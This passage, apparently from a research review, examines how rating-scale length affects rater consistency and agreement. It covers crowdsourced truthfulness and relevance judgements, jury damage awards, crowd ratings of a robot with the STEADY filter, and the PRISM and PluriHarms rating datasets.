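They also compared the average ratings that the same statements received on different scales. The correlations were about 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones, which they took as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales. But each average came from only ten workers. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single worker, the Spearman-Brown formula gives these averages a reliability of 0.41 to 0.60. We would therefore expect two panels of ten to correlate about this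 weakly even if they used the same scale, so the low correlations aren't evidence that the scale affects people's judgements.

Exact agreement fell as the scale got longer. Each worker also rated one obviously true and one obviously false statement. The share of these answers at the correct end of the scale was 89% with three levels, 73% with six levels and 51% with the slider.

The slider also had the lowest completion rate, with 25% of the workers who started the task completing it, compared with 33% for six levels and 35% for three. About half gave up on the task whichever scale they used, but the share who failed the quality checks rose from 12% with three levels to 22% with the slider. To pass, a worker had to rate an obviously true statement higher than an obviously false one and spend at least two seconds on each item. Someone answering at random would pass the comparison a third of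 the time with three levels and about half the time with the slider, because ties are rarer on a long scale. So if workers had been equally careful on both, slightly fewer should have failed with the slider. Roitero and colleagues suggest that workers were less comfortable with the slider. The checks may also have made the slider ratings look better by removing more of the careless workers.

### Judging search results with two levels, four, 101 or any number

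Comparing search engines requires people to judge how relevant each document is to a query. In a series of experiments, crowd workers judged the same 4,269 documents, retrieved by search systems for 18 topics, on four scales: two levels, four levels, a slider from 0 to 100, and magnitude estimation. In magnitude estimation, a worker gives the first document any positive number and then chooses later numbers in proportion, so a document that seems twice as relevant gets a number twice as large. Experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already marked most of the documents relevant or not relevant, and another group of experts had rated some of them on four levels.

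In *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments*, Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro (2021) found that workers agreed with experts about equally well on all four scales, but agreed with one another more on the finer ones. Some of the extra agreement among workers is probably automatic, because finer scales lose less information to rounding. The extra agreement still counts against the idea that long scales badly confuse people, because a large increase in noise would have cancelled it out.

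*Cheap IR Evaluation* (Roitero, 2020) found that alpha was substantially higher with the slider than with magnitude estimation, which has no upper limit. Slider ratings also matched the experts' ordering of documents more often. With magnitude estimation, one worker might start at 10 and another at 500, so researchers have to rescale the ratings before comparing them. Rescaling can't remove every difference, because people also have different ideas of how much more relevant one document is than another (Maddalena and Mizzaro, 2017, *On crowdsourcing relevance magnitudes for information retrieval evaluation*).

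A possible drawback of a slider is that a worker who has given one document 100 cannot rate a better one higher. Roitero found that workers reused the same end of the scale within a task in 31% of the judgements where this was possible. Most of those workers probably meant to give equal ratings. By two different estimates, the end of the scale restricted workers in only 9% or 15% of judgements.

Most workers also used far fewer than 101 points. Multiples of ten made up 60% of the relevance ratings, and 41% of all the ratings were either 0 or 100. When workers judged politicians' statements with the same kind of slider, only 35% of their ratings were multiples of ten. It is therefore hard to say how many points a 101-point scale has in practice, since many of the people judging documents treated it as a two-point scale with some room for ratings in between.

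### Merging fine ratings afterwards

Researchers can turn ratings from 0 to 100 into good-or-bad ratings later, but they can't recover the finer ratings from good-or-bad ones. If merging scale points in this way works well, that is a reason to collect fine ratings by default, even when the final use needs only two categories.

Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019), in *On Transforming Relevance Scales*, studied how to convert relevance ratings to scales with fewer points, and Roitero's thesis gives the results in detail. There are 100 places to cut a 101-point scale in two and 161,700 ways to cut it into four. One way to choose a cut is to maximise agreement among the workers. For the whole collection, the best cut was at 58, with anything higher counted as relevant. Agreement was much lower for cuts at the ends of the scale. When anything above 0 counted as relevant, the alpha between individual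 workers and the combined verdict of the others was only 0.21.

Choosing the cut for individual topics by maximising agreement sometimes gave meaningless results. On two of the topics, this method counted only ratings of 100 as relevant. No worker had rated any document on those topics 100, so every document was classed as irrelevant and the workers agreed completely. This did not happen when the researchers chose the cut by comparing the merged ratings with a separate set collected on the coarse scale.

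The best place to divide a four-level scale into two levels also depended on who had done the rating. The experts' ratings matched the official judgements best when "marginally relevant" documents were counted as relevant, but the workers' ratings usually matched better when those documents were counted as irrelevant, because the workers were more lenient. On one topic, the experts had marked 34 of 342 documents relevant, while workers using a two-level scale had marked 197. Moving the dividing point can correct for this leniency, but only if the workers used a scale with more than two points.

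Roitero then tested whether the merged ratings were still useful by ranking search systems with them and comparing the result with the ranking from the official two-level judgements. With one cut for all topics, the rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.77 for ratings originally made on 101 levels and 0.71 to 0.73 for those made on four. The longer scale had only a small advantage, but at least it did no harm. Choosing a different cut for each topic made little difference overall.

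Merging scale levels barely improved the workers' agreement on the politicians' statements. Roitero and colleagues tried merging 101 levels into six or three, and six into three. They tested a 1% sample of the roughly 75 million ways to merge 101 levels into six. Alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15 throughout. Merging removes small disagreements, such as a 70 against an 80, but these workers often disagreed about whether a statement was true at all.

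Merging the fact-checkers' levels was more successful. On the original six levels, the workers' average ratings for neighbouring levels never differed significantly. When Roitero and colleagues combined the six levels into two, the workers' averages clearly separated true statements from false ones on all three scales. The ratings were the same in both analyses, but the difference was much easier to detect because each group now contained 60 statements instead of 20 and the two groups were further apart in truthfulness. The average of ten workers' ratings was fairly good at distinguishing true statements from false ones, but poor at distinguishing false statements from outrageously false ones.

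### The same items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li and colleagues changed the scale's endpoints without fixing how many different answers people could give. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items, 25 from each of six collections, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They used the three scales in random order, with about a week or more between sessions to make them less likely to remember their earlier ratings.

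The reliability of the whole panel was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. To find the reliability of a single rater, we can rearrange the Spearman-Brown formula:

r = R / (m − (m − 1)R)

With m = 12, this gives 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The differences between the scales were hard to see in the panel figures because averaging twelve people's ratings hides most of the noise. The same conversion gives these single-rater values for each kind of item.

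| What the students rated | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Toxicity of a text | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Response to a moral dilemma | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quality of a summary | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Quality of a chatbot's answer | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Truthfulness of an answer | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| All 150 items | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

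Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so the columns do not correspond to 6, 11 and 101 scale points. A student could answer 3.7 out of 5, for example. For chatbot answers, the instructions for the 0–5 scale mentioned one decimal place, which allows 51 different answers, compared with eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10. The experiment therefore compares numeric ranges, and having more scale points could affect the results only if students chose to round to whole numbers.

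No range was best for every task. As the range widened, single-rater reliability rose steadily for summaries, fell for truthfulness, and hardly changed for moral dilemmas. With only 25 items of each kind, some of these differences are surely due to chance.

The low overall reliability on the 0–10 scale also comes almost entirely from the men. Li and colleagues report reliability separately for the six men and the six women. Converted to single-rater values, the men's reliability was 0.61 on 0–5, 0.46 on 0–10 and 0.59 on 0–100, while the women's was 0.70, 0.70 and 0.66. In a group of six, one or two people having a bad session would be enough to cause the men's dip, so it is weak evidence against 0–10 scales. We also can't infer much from it about crowd workers, who usually have less education and less time for each item than graduate students.

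### Wrongdoing in points and in dollars

Unlike the studies described so far, *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) asked people to judge how badly someone had behaved. The experiment was about punitive damages, the extra money that a court can make a defendant pay as punishment. People eligible for jury service considered personal injury cases against companies and judged how outrageous the defendant's actions were, how severe the punishment should be, and how many dollars the defendant should pay.

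*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reports that participants largely agreed when they rated outrageousness and the severity of punishment on a bounded scale from 0 to 6. Their dollar awards were much more erratic, and remained so when the researchers pooled the separate answers of random groups of twelve to form synthetic juries.

Kahneman and colleagues see this as typical of scales with no upper limit. Imagine three jurors who all rate a company's conduct 5 out of 6. One might think a severe punishment is $200,000, another $2 million and the third $20 million. On the 0–6 scale, a harsh rater and a lenient one can differ by at most six points, but in dollars one can give many times what the other gives, with no limit. The workers who judged search results with magnitude estimation could also choose numbers as large as they liked, but each judged eight documents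 in a task, so researchers could see who used large numbers and rescale the scores. A real jury makes only one award, so nobody can tell from it whether the jurors were unusually angry or just think in larger sums.

Discussion doesn't seem to make juries' dollar awards more alike. In a later study by Kahneman and colleagues, with over 500 mock juries, deliberation made large awards much larger and small awards smaller. The book *Punitive Damages*, which covers experiments with more than 600 mock juries, describes two real and identical cases against the carmaker BMW, heard by the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other nothing.

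The comparison between points and dollars tests more than scale length. Dollars have no upper limit and no agreed standard for what counts as a lot. They also raise a different question, because a juror can reasonably think that a large company should pay more for equally outrageous conduct, and company size did strongly affect the awards. A scale from 0 to 100 also has many points, but its fixed top gives everyone a shared reference. The relevance ratings suggest that a fixed top matters, since the slider produced more agreement than free numbers did.

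### Why the results differ, and what they say about behaviour

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from their use of different statistics. Preston and Colman's 0.94 measures how consistently people repeat their own ratings, while the truthfulness study's 0.13 measures how well different people agree, which partly explains the gap. Li and colleagues' panel figures are high because they describe the average of twelve people's ratings. A single student's reliability for the truthfulness of an answer was only about 0.3, so comparing the three studies' figures directly would exaggerate the difference between students and crowd workers.

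The scales also differed in their labels. In the truthfulness study, every point on the three- and six-level scales had a label, while the slider had only numbers. Labels can help raters put their cut points in similar places, so a short labelled scale may do better than its length alone would suggest. Preston and Colman labelled only the ends of their scales, which might partly explain why those with two to four points did so poorly, although the loss of information on short scales would have the same effect. An experiment would need to vary labels and length separately to test this.

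Raters agreed least about truthfulness in both studies that included it, but they agreed quite a lot about moral dilemmas and outrageous conduct. A likely reason is that most people can't tell from memory whether a politician's claim about the carbon tax is correct, whereas they share many views about what counts as bad conduct. The items in the moral studies may also have varied more, which could be another reason for the difference.

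Preston and Colman were cautious about extending their results and called for similar research on ratings of other people's behaviour. Judging behaviour differs from judging a text in ways that could affect agreement. A rater can reread a summary, but a clip of a robot carrying a tray contains several events, and two raters may disagree because one noticed a near-collision that the other missed. Adding scale points would not prevent that kind of disagreement. Raters who watch the same clip do at least have the same evidence, unlike people remembering different meals.

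Very short scales lose information, and long ones bring little or no further gain. This finding is the most likely to carry over to ratings of behaviour, because it appears with different tasks and also follows from the arithmetic of rounding. The exact peak at eight or nine points is much less likely to carry over, because it rests on small differences among people rating their own experiences. For measuring how much raters disagree, there is no good substitute for ratings of behaviour, such as those from the experiment in which crowd workers judged a robot on both a binary scale and a scale from 0 to 10.

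## Crowd workers judging a robot on two scales

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 Mechanical Turk workers short clips of a robot trying to press a green button. Half of the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

Each clip lasted three seconds and showed a single movement of the robot's gripper, about four or five centimetres left, right, forwards, backwards or down. A hundred clips in order made up six attempts by a partly trained robot, three of them successful. The same hundred clips then repeated without notice. Yu and colleagues left negative numbers off the longer scale because a zero in the middle would have shown workers where good ends and bad begins. Both groups took just under half an hour, so the extra scale points added almost no time.

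Workers who noticed the repeat could have copied their earlier answers. In a pilot study, three robot experts didn't notice it. Three people are too few to rule out copying, but small gripper movements look much alike, so memory probably didn't help the workers much.

### How often workers repeated their own ratings

Workers who rated clips as good or bad gave a clip the same rating both times in 76.3% of cases. On the 0–10 scale, workers repeated their exact rating in only 25.2% of cases, but their two ratings were within one point of each other in 58.2% and within two points in 77.7%. Agreement on the two-point scale was significantly higher than exact or within-one-point agreement on the 0–10 scale, but not significantly higher than within-two-point agreement (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference disappears if small mismatches are allowed.

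A wide enough window will always close the gap, because self-agreement within ±10 is always 100%. The conclusion so depends on whether two points is a small mismatch. On an eleven-point scale, a window of ±2 covers up to five of the eleven answers, so a 5 counts as agreeing with anything from 3 to 7. With a window of ±1, the 0–10 group was still 18 percentage points behind.

Wider windows also increase agreement by chance. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns that counting adjacent scores as agreement inflates the result on short scales. If raters used all the scale points equally often, the correction for chance would look like this.

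| Criterion | Observed self-agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| 0–10, exact | 25.2% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 0–10, within ±1 | 58.2% | 25.6% | 44% |
| 0–10, within ±2 | 77.7% | 40.5% | 63% |

The correction leaves the order unchanged. The 0–10 ratings are still behind at ±1, and at ±2 they are further ahead than before.

This arithmetic is only illustrative, because real raters don't use all the points equally. Eight people who judged simulated agents for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating classes, and some of them put only one clip in a class. The correction depends heavily on which points raters use. A worker who chose at random among the points from 4 to 8, with equal probability, would agree with their own earlier ratings within ±2 in 76% of cases, so an observed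 77.7% would be barely better than chance. Tinsley and Weiss raise the same objection to a reliability index that assumes random raters use every point equally, because it comes out too high when judges avoid the ends of the scale.

The good-or-bad scale is also lenient, since two impressions almost half the range apart can both count as good. A fairer test would merge the 0–10 ratings into good and bad before measuring self-agreement, but Yu and colleagues don't report that figure.

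Quadratically weighted kappa doesn't require choosing a window. According to the published percentages, 33.0% of the repeated ratings changed by one point, 19.5% by two and 22.3% by three or more. How far the last group moved isn't known. If those ratings were as widely scattered as random answers that differ by at least three points, their average squared gap would be about 32, which makes the overall average 8.3. If all the points were used equally often, the squared gap expected by chance would be 20, so weighted kappa would be 1 − 8.3/20 = 0.58. If the large changes averaged closer to four points, it would be about 0.75. Both values are above the 0.53 for the good-or-bad scale.

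Yu and colleagues are probably right that the 0–10 ratings were about as consistent as the binary ones, but the ±2 window is a weak argument for it.

### Did the longer scale make workers noisier?

We can also use the cut-point model to check whether the same amount of noise would explain the results on both scales. If raters' impressions differ by 0.15 of the range on average, the model predicts that they match exactly on 26% of clips with eleven points, close to the workers' 25.2%. The first model column below shows the model's other predictions for that amount of noise. The second column assumes that impressions are slightly more precise but that workers guess a tenth of the time.

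| Criterion | Observed | Noise only | Less noise, 10% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 85% | 80% |
| 0–10, exact | 25.2% | 26% | 24% |
| 0–10, within ±1 | 58.2% | 60% | 58% |
| 0–10, within ±2 | 77.7% | 82% | 78% |

The model predicts too few large changes with noise alone, but adding some guessing brings it to within about a point of all three 0–10 figures. The close fit isn't very impressive, since the model has two adjustable numbers, but a guessing rate of 10% is plausible. Yu and colleagues screened workers only by their record on earlier tasks (at least 50 approved, with an approval rate of at least 95%), and in the experiment on politicians' claims, 12–22% of the workers failed the quality checks.

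The good-or-bad figure is more informative because it was not used to fit the model. If choosing among eleven answers had made people's impressions noisier, the workers with only two answers should have beaten the prediction of 80%, but they fell slightly short of it. The shortfall may mean nothing, because the two groups were different people and the model assumes that the clips were evenly spread from bad to good. But there is no sign here of the extra noise that Sun and colleagues built into their simulations.

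### Drift between the two sessions

Workers also changed how generous they were. Yu and colleagues counted a worker as biased if their average rating moved by more than 5% of the range, which is 0.5 on the 0–10 scale and 0.05 on the binary scale (bad = 0, good = 1). By this measure, 33 of the 45 workers on the binary scale and 41 of the 45 on the 0–10 scale were biased. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher. Yu and colleagues suggest that the task was simple and workers expected the robot to do well at it.

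Random changes would produce some of this drift. If each changed rating were equally likely to go up or down, about a quarter of the binary workers would cross the threshold. Only a few per cent of the 0–10 workers would, because their averages vary less relative to the threshold. The observed shares, 73% and 91%, are much higher, so most of the drift is probably real.

Yu and colleagues also compared each worker's first hundred ratings with their second hundred, and found a significant difference for 15 workers who used the binary scale and 27 who used the 0–10 scale. They take this as support for the idea that binary ratings change less, but also note that 0–10 ratings are more sensitive to change. That sensitivity weakens their interpretation, because the same shift in attitude is easier to detect on the longer scale. A worker who becomes slightly more generous will raise many ratings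 from 6 to 7, but on the binary scale will change only the ratings of borderline clips.

Drift also lowers self-agreement, even when a worker ranks the clips in the same order both times. A correlation between the two sessions would separate drift from random error, but Yu and colleagues don't report one.

### Differences between workers

Yu and colleagues compared each worker's ratings with those of the other 44 workers in the same group, correcting for the large number of tests. On average, a worker's ratings differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others on the binary scale and 84.4% on the 0–10 scale.

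These percentages mostly reflect differences in severity and in how workers spread their ratings over the scale, rather than disagreement about particular clips. They come from the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two whole sets of ratings without pairing them by clip. For example, two workers who each call half the clips good would count as alike even if they disagreed about every clip. The test would also count two workers as different if they ranked the clips identically but one was a point harsher.

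The test is also more powerful on the longer scale, for the same reason that drift is easier to detect there. In the cut-point model, it takes roughly twice as many good-or-bad ratings as 0–10 ratings to detect a given difference in severity. Part of the increase from 58.1% to 84.4% would therefore appear even if the two groups contained the same people. Yu and colleagues report no kappa, alpha or ICC between workers, so we can't tell from the experiment how well two non-experts agree about a particular robot movement.

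Still, the workers clearly differed a lot in severity on both scales, so anyone who pools their ratings would have to deal with that.

### Ratings compared with what a learning algorithm needs

Consistency is only useful if the ratings are also right. Yu and colleagues checked this against a fully trained version of the robot's control program, which assigns each possible movement a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Three well-known methods of learning from human feedback each assume that ratings track a different function of Q:

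- COACH assumes the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the situation itself.
- TAMER, in their account, assumes the action's share of the total, Q(s, a) / Σ Q(s, aᵢ), summed over all the available actions.
- Policy Shaping assumes the action's rank among the alternatives.

For each worker, they calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and each of these targets. They had expected binary ratings to do better, but found no significant difference for any of the three (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75).

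With 45 workers in each group, a comparison like this can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The result makes it unlikely that the 0–10 ratings were much worse, but smaller differences in either direction are possible.

The task also left little room for the longer scale to do better. The robot's reward was between 0.4 and 0.5 for moving towards the button and between −0.4 and −0.5 for moving away, with larger amounts only for pressing the button or going down in the wrong place. Most clips therefore showed a movement that was either right or wrong, which a good-or-bad rating can express. A finer scale might add more for a task like tidying a kitchen, which a robot can do badly, passably or very well.

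### How the STEADY filter works

A learning algorithm must separate praise from criticism. This is easy when workers can only answer good or bad, but one worker may give a 4 out of 10 as a rebuke and another as mild approval. Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to infer which is meant from each worker's own ratings, without labelled examples.

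STEADY starts by collecting a worker's first 20 ratings. It puts those above the worker's average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.

STEADY then places each new rating in whichever group keeps the two groups further apart. It measures how far apart they are by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the ratings in one group would have to move to turn it into the other. When the groups don't overlap, this is just the difference between their averages. Suppose the positive group is 7, 8 and 9 and the negative group is 2, 3 and 4, so the distance is 5. Adding a new rating of 6 would reduce the distance to 4.5 if it went in the positive group and to 4.25 if it went in the negative group, so STEADY labels it positive. By the same calculation, a 5 is negative.

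If a harsher worker's ratings fall into two groups, one of 4, 5 and 6 and the other of 0, 1 and 2, even a 4 counts as positive. The dividing line depends on how harshly the worker rates, whereas a fixed cut at 5 would treat most of this worker's positive ratings as negative.

Next, STEADY gives the rating a weight, which Yu and colleagues call its confidence degree. Let A be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the averages of the two groups, and B the share that lies between the group's average and the rating. Then

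confidence = 1 + A + B

if the rating is on the outer side of its group's average, away from the other group, and

confidence = 1 − A + B

if it is on the inner side. For example, if the positive ratings are normally distributed around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the negative average is 3, then A is about 0.5. A rating of 9 gets a weight of 1.84. The second formula is odd, though. It gives a 7 a weight of 0.84 and a 6 a weight of 0.98, so a rating counts for more as it approaches the negative group. With a minus sign before B, the weights would be 0.16 and 0.02, which fits the idea of confidence much better, so the published formula may contain a misprint.

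Finally, if the new rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY tries to correct ratings that ended up in the wrong group. It moves the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive group, unless the new rating is itself the lowest or highest. The learning algorithm then receives the label (plus or minus) multiplied by the confidence.

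### What the robot learned

Yu and colleagues tested the filter with TAMER, which uses a person's ratings as the reward. They trained 225 models, 45 for each of five kinds of feedback, and each model learned from a single worker. They ran every model ten times on the real robot and scored it with the original reward, which could range from −50 to 14.

The models trained with STEADY did best, with an average return 4.22 higher than models trained on good-or-bad ratings and 5.12 higher than those trained on raw 0–10 ratings. All of STEADY's leads were statistically significant. These differences imply that the models trained on raw ratings averaged 0.90 lower than those trained on good-or-bad ratings. Before training, 5 was subtracted from each raw rating because TAMER performs poorly without negative feedback.

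| Feedback used for training | Average return compared with good or bad |
|---|---|
| 0–10 with STEADY | +4.22 |
| Good or bad | 0 |
| 0–10, cut into good and bad at 5 | −0.77 |
| 0–10, raw | −0.90 |
| 0–10, cut at the average of the last 20 ratings | −1.85 |

For comparison, pressing the button was worth 10, so a lead of 4.22 is substantial.

STEADY uses only the worker's own ratings, so whatever the robot gained over training on the raw numbers must have come from information already in those numbers that TAMER couldn't use directly. This is better evidence for the value of a longer scale than the self-agreement figures are. It is less clear which part of the filter produced the gain, because STEADY both adapts the dividing line to each worker and weights the ratings, and no condition tested one without the other. The moving average also adapts its dividing line, yet it did worst, perhaps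 because a run of bad movements lowers the average until the least bad of them counts as good.

Yu and colleagues developed STEADY with the same workers' ratings that they tested it on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They didn't adjust the binary ratings in any comparable way, such as by giving less weight to workers who contradicted themselves. The task was also deliberately easy, with 700 possible situations and five actions. The researchers expect the result to carry over to harder tasks, because the filter changes the ratings and not the learning algorithm, but they didn't test this.

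Because each model had a single trainer, the experiment also avoided the problem of combining a harsh worker's ratings with a lenient one's. Each worker saw each clip only twice, within half an hour, so we don't know how ratings would change over days or weeks.

### Later work on rating robots

No one seems to have directly replicated the study. Yu's list of publications, which runs to 2025, includes several later studies of how people teach robots, but none repeats the two-scale comparison or tests STEADY again.

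Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, had two groups of 18 online workers watch a robot make tea and score it from 0 to 100. One group rated its performance, and the other estimated how much of the task it had completed. In one version, the robot dropped the cup at the beginning and carried on without it. By the end, the average performance rating was 91 and the average progress rating was 23. Performance ratings also varied much more between workers, with an average standard deviation of 28.3 points, compared with 15.6 for progress.

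Both groups had the same number of scale points, so the difference came from what they were asked. Someone rating performance has to decide whether to judge the latest movement, which may be flawless, or the whole attempt, which cannot succeed without a cup. The button-pressing clips may have caused similar confusion. In the other three versions with mistakes, progress ratings again varied less, but two of those differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

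In the same paper, Yu and colleagues cite their earlier experiment and describe human feedback as consistent only if we treat it as an approximate value. This summary is more cautious than saying that the difference between the scales disappears, and it fits the data better.

Drift also appeared when people rated an agent continuously. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed ratings from 50 people who had moved a continuous control between −1 and 1 while watching a game-playing agent learn, for five or ten minutes per game. Similar behaviour often received very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. Because they compared similar-looking behaviour and did not replay identical clips, some of the difference in ratings could reflect real differences in behaviour, so the button-pressing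 experiment is a cleaner test of drift.

Their remedy is to compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, and to treat two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the range. On a 0–10 scale that would be half a point, a much narrower tolerance than ±2. Removing either rule made the trained agents perform worse.

People can also disagree because each consistently applies a different standard. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which players look for three cards that fit together. When the robot failed, nine people gave partial credit only for picking cards from the solution, seven only for following more of the game's rules, and 20 for both. A simple formula based on the number of correct cards and the number of rules followed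 explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores on average, although much of that comes from the gap between successes and failures.

Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to score millions of new boards, and trained a separate model on each set of scores. The best model solved every test board and the worst solved 3.2%. The formulas contained no random error, so each simulated teacher had perfect self-agreement.

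## Harm and quality ratings in published datasets

Companies and researchers who collect ratings for real use choose one scale and keep to it, so we can't use their datasets to measure the effect of adding a scale point. The datasets do show how people rate chatbot answers and harmful requests, about which two careful raters may hold different opinions. If each person rates an item only once, we can't tell whether two raters disagree because their opinions differ or because one of them had a lapse of attention. To find out, we need to know whether each person would give the same rating again.

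### Two datasets with 100-point scales

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 chatbots and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from the rater. At the start of a conversation, up to four chatbots answered the same message. The person then continued with the chatbot they had rated highest, and rated two alternative answers from it at every later turn. Kirk and colleagues concede that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings, because using it takes more thought.

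In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had each of 100 online workers rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle was given as an example of 0, and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100. A language model had written versions of several thousand starting requests at eleven levels, from harmless to plainly harmful. Nearly two thirds of the final 150 came from the middle three levels, where people were most likely to disagree.

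The workers' ratings varied most in the middle and upper-middle part of the range, partly because ratings that average near either end of the scale have less room to vary. If a request has an average rating of 10, the standard deviation can't exceed 30, but at an average of 50 it can reach 50.

In their analysis of PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that the content of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The workers' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences of opinion, since two people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree about what is harmful. But nobody rated the same request twice, so we can't tell a steady opinion from a slip.

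### Similar items, different ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared each person's ratings of similar prompts as a substitute for repeated ratings. They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

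These figures are less alarming than they look, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points as about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's ratings. If such changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, whether the changes are typically large or small. The workers who rated robot clips from 0 to 10 also changed their ratings by at least two points, a fifth of the range, on 41.8% of exact repeats.

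In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical chatbot answers, so many of the pairs were not true repeats. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better. The 65 pairs with identical answers are 9.5% of the 683 pairs. The true rate of inconsistency for identical answers must be higher, because the 683 include an unknown number of pairs with different answers.

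Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs and that the average gap was 23.7 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the same 683 pairs, four fifths of which differ by less than 15 points. They fit much better with a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, used as a robustness check, in which 54.9% were inconsistent. That rate was nearly the same for loosely similar and identical prompts, so differences between prompts can't have caused much of it. Most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same message, which people rated side by side; the opening turns alone could supply about 48,000 such pairs. If so, a gap of 15 points would usually reflect a preference for one answer over the other, not inconsistent rating.

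The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and the other four unequal in harm, but the 35.7% includes all seven. On the four unequal pairs, raters scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher in 106 cases and more than 15 points lower in 31. The figure therefore counts 106 sensible distinctions as inconsistencies.

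The three equivalent pairs are a better test.

| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Differ by up to 15 | Differ by 16–30 | Differ by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 14% | 22% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 18% | 24% |

Across these pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. Even these pairs are not quite equivalent. One version of the app request says that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference in another pair, about self-injury. The average ratings of the two reactor requests also differ by 15 points, so the raters as a group thought one was worse. A shift that many raters share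 isn't random error, whether the wording or the substance caused it.

Ordinary imprecision still doesn't explain why so many ratings differed by a large amount. If normally distributed noise kept 63% of the app ratings within 15 points of each other, under 8% would differ by more than 30, but 22% did. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. People seem to have been fairly consistent most of the time and very inconsistent occasionally, much like the robot raters, whose results fit a model with some guessing.

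### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different ratings to an identical answer from the same chatbot. To explain the differences, they sorted the cases into four kinds of response, drawing on sixty years of research into opinion surveys.

| Kind of response | Meaning | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
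| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model rated 87 and 54 | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | 4 | A chatbot that only repeated the question rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
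| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The distinctions are useful for choosing a remedy. A clearer question can help someone who is torn between two ways of judging an answer, but not someone who has no view about greetings.

The counts are much weaker evidence. All 44 cases were selected because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the sample leaves out everybody who answered consistently. It can't show that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes or that genuine preferences are rare, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate such rates. The three ratings of "Hello" probably account for three of the 44 cases, since each differs from the other two by at least 40 points.

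The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, and they found preferences about greetings and thanks implausible. All 18 inconsistencies on such generic content were classified as non-attitudes. This strong association mostly follows from how they assigned the categories, though they took it as a sign that the categories were meaningful. They acknowledge that the mapping was a matter of interpretation and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

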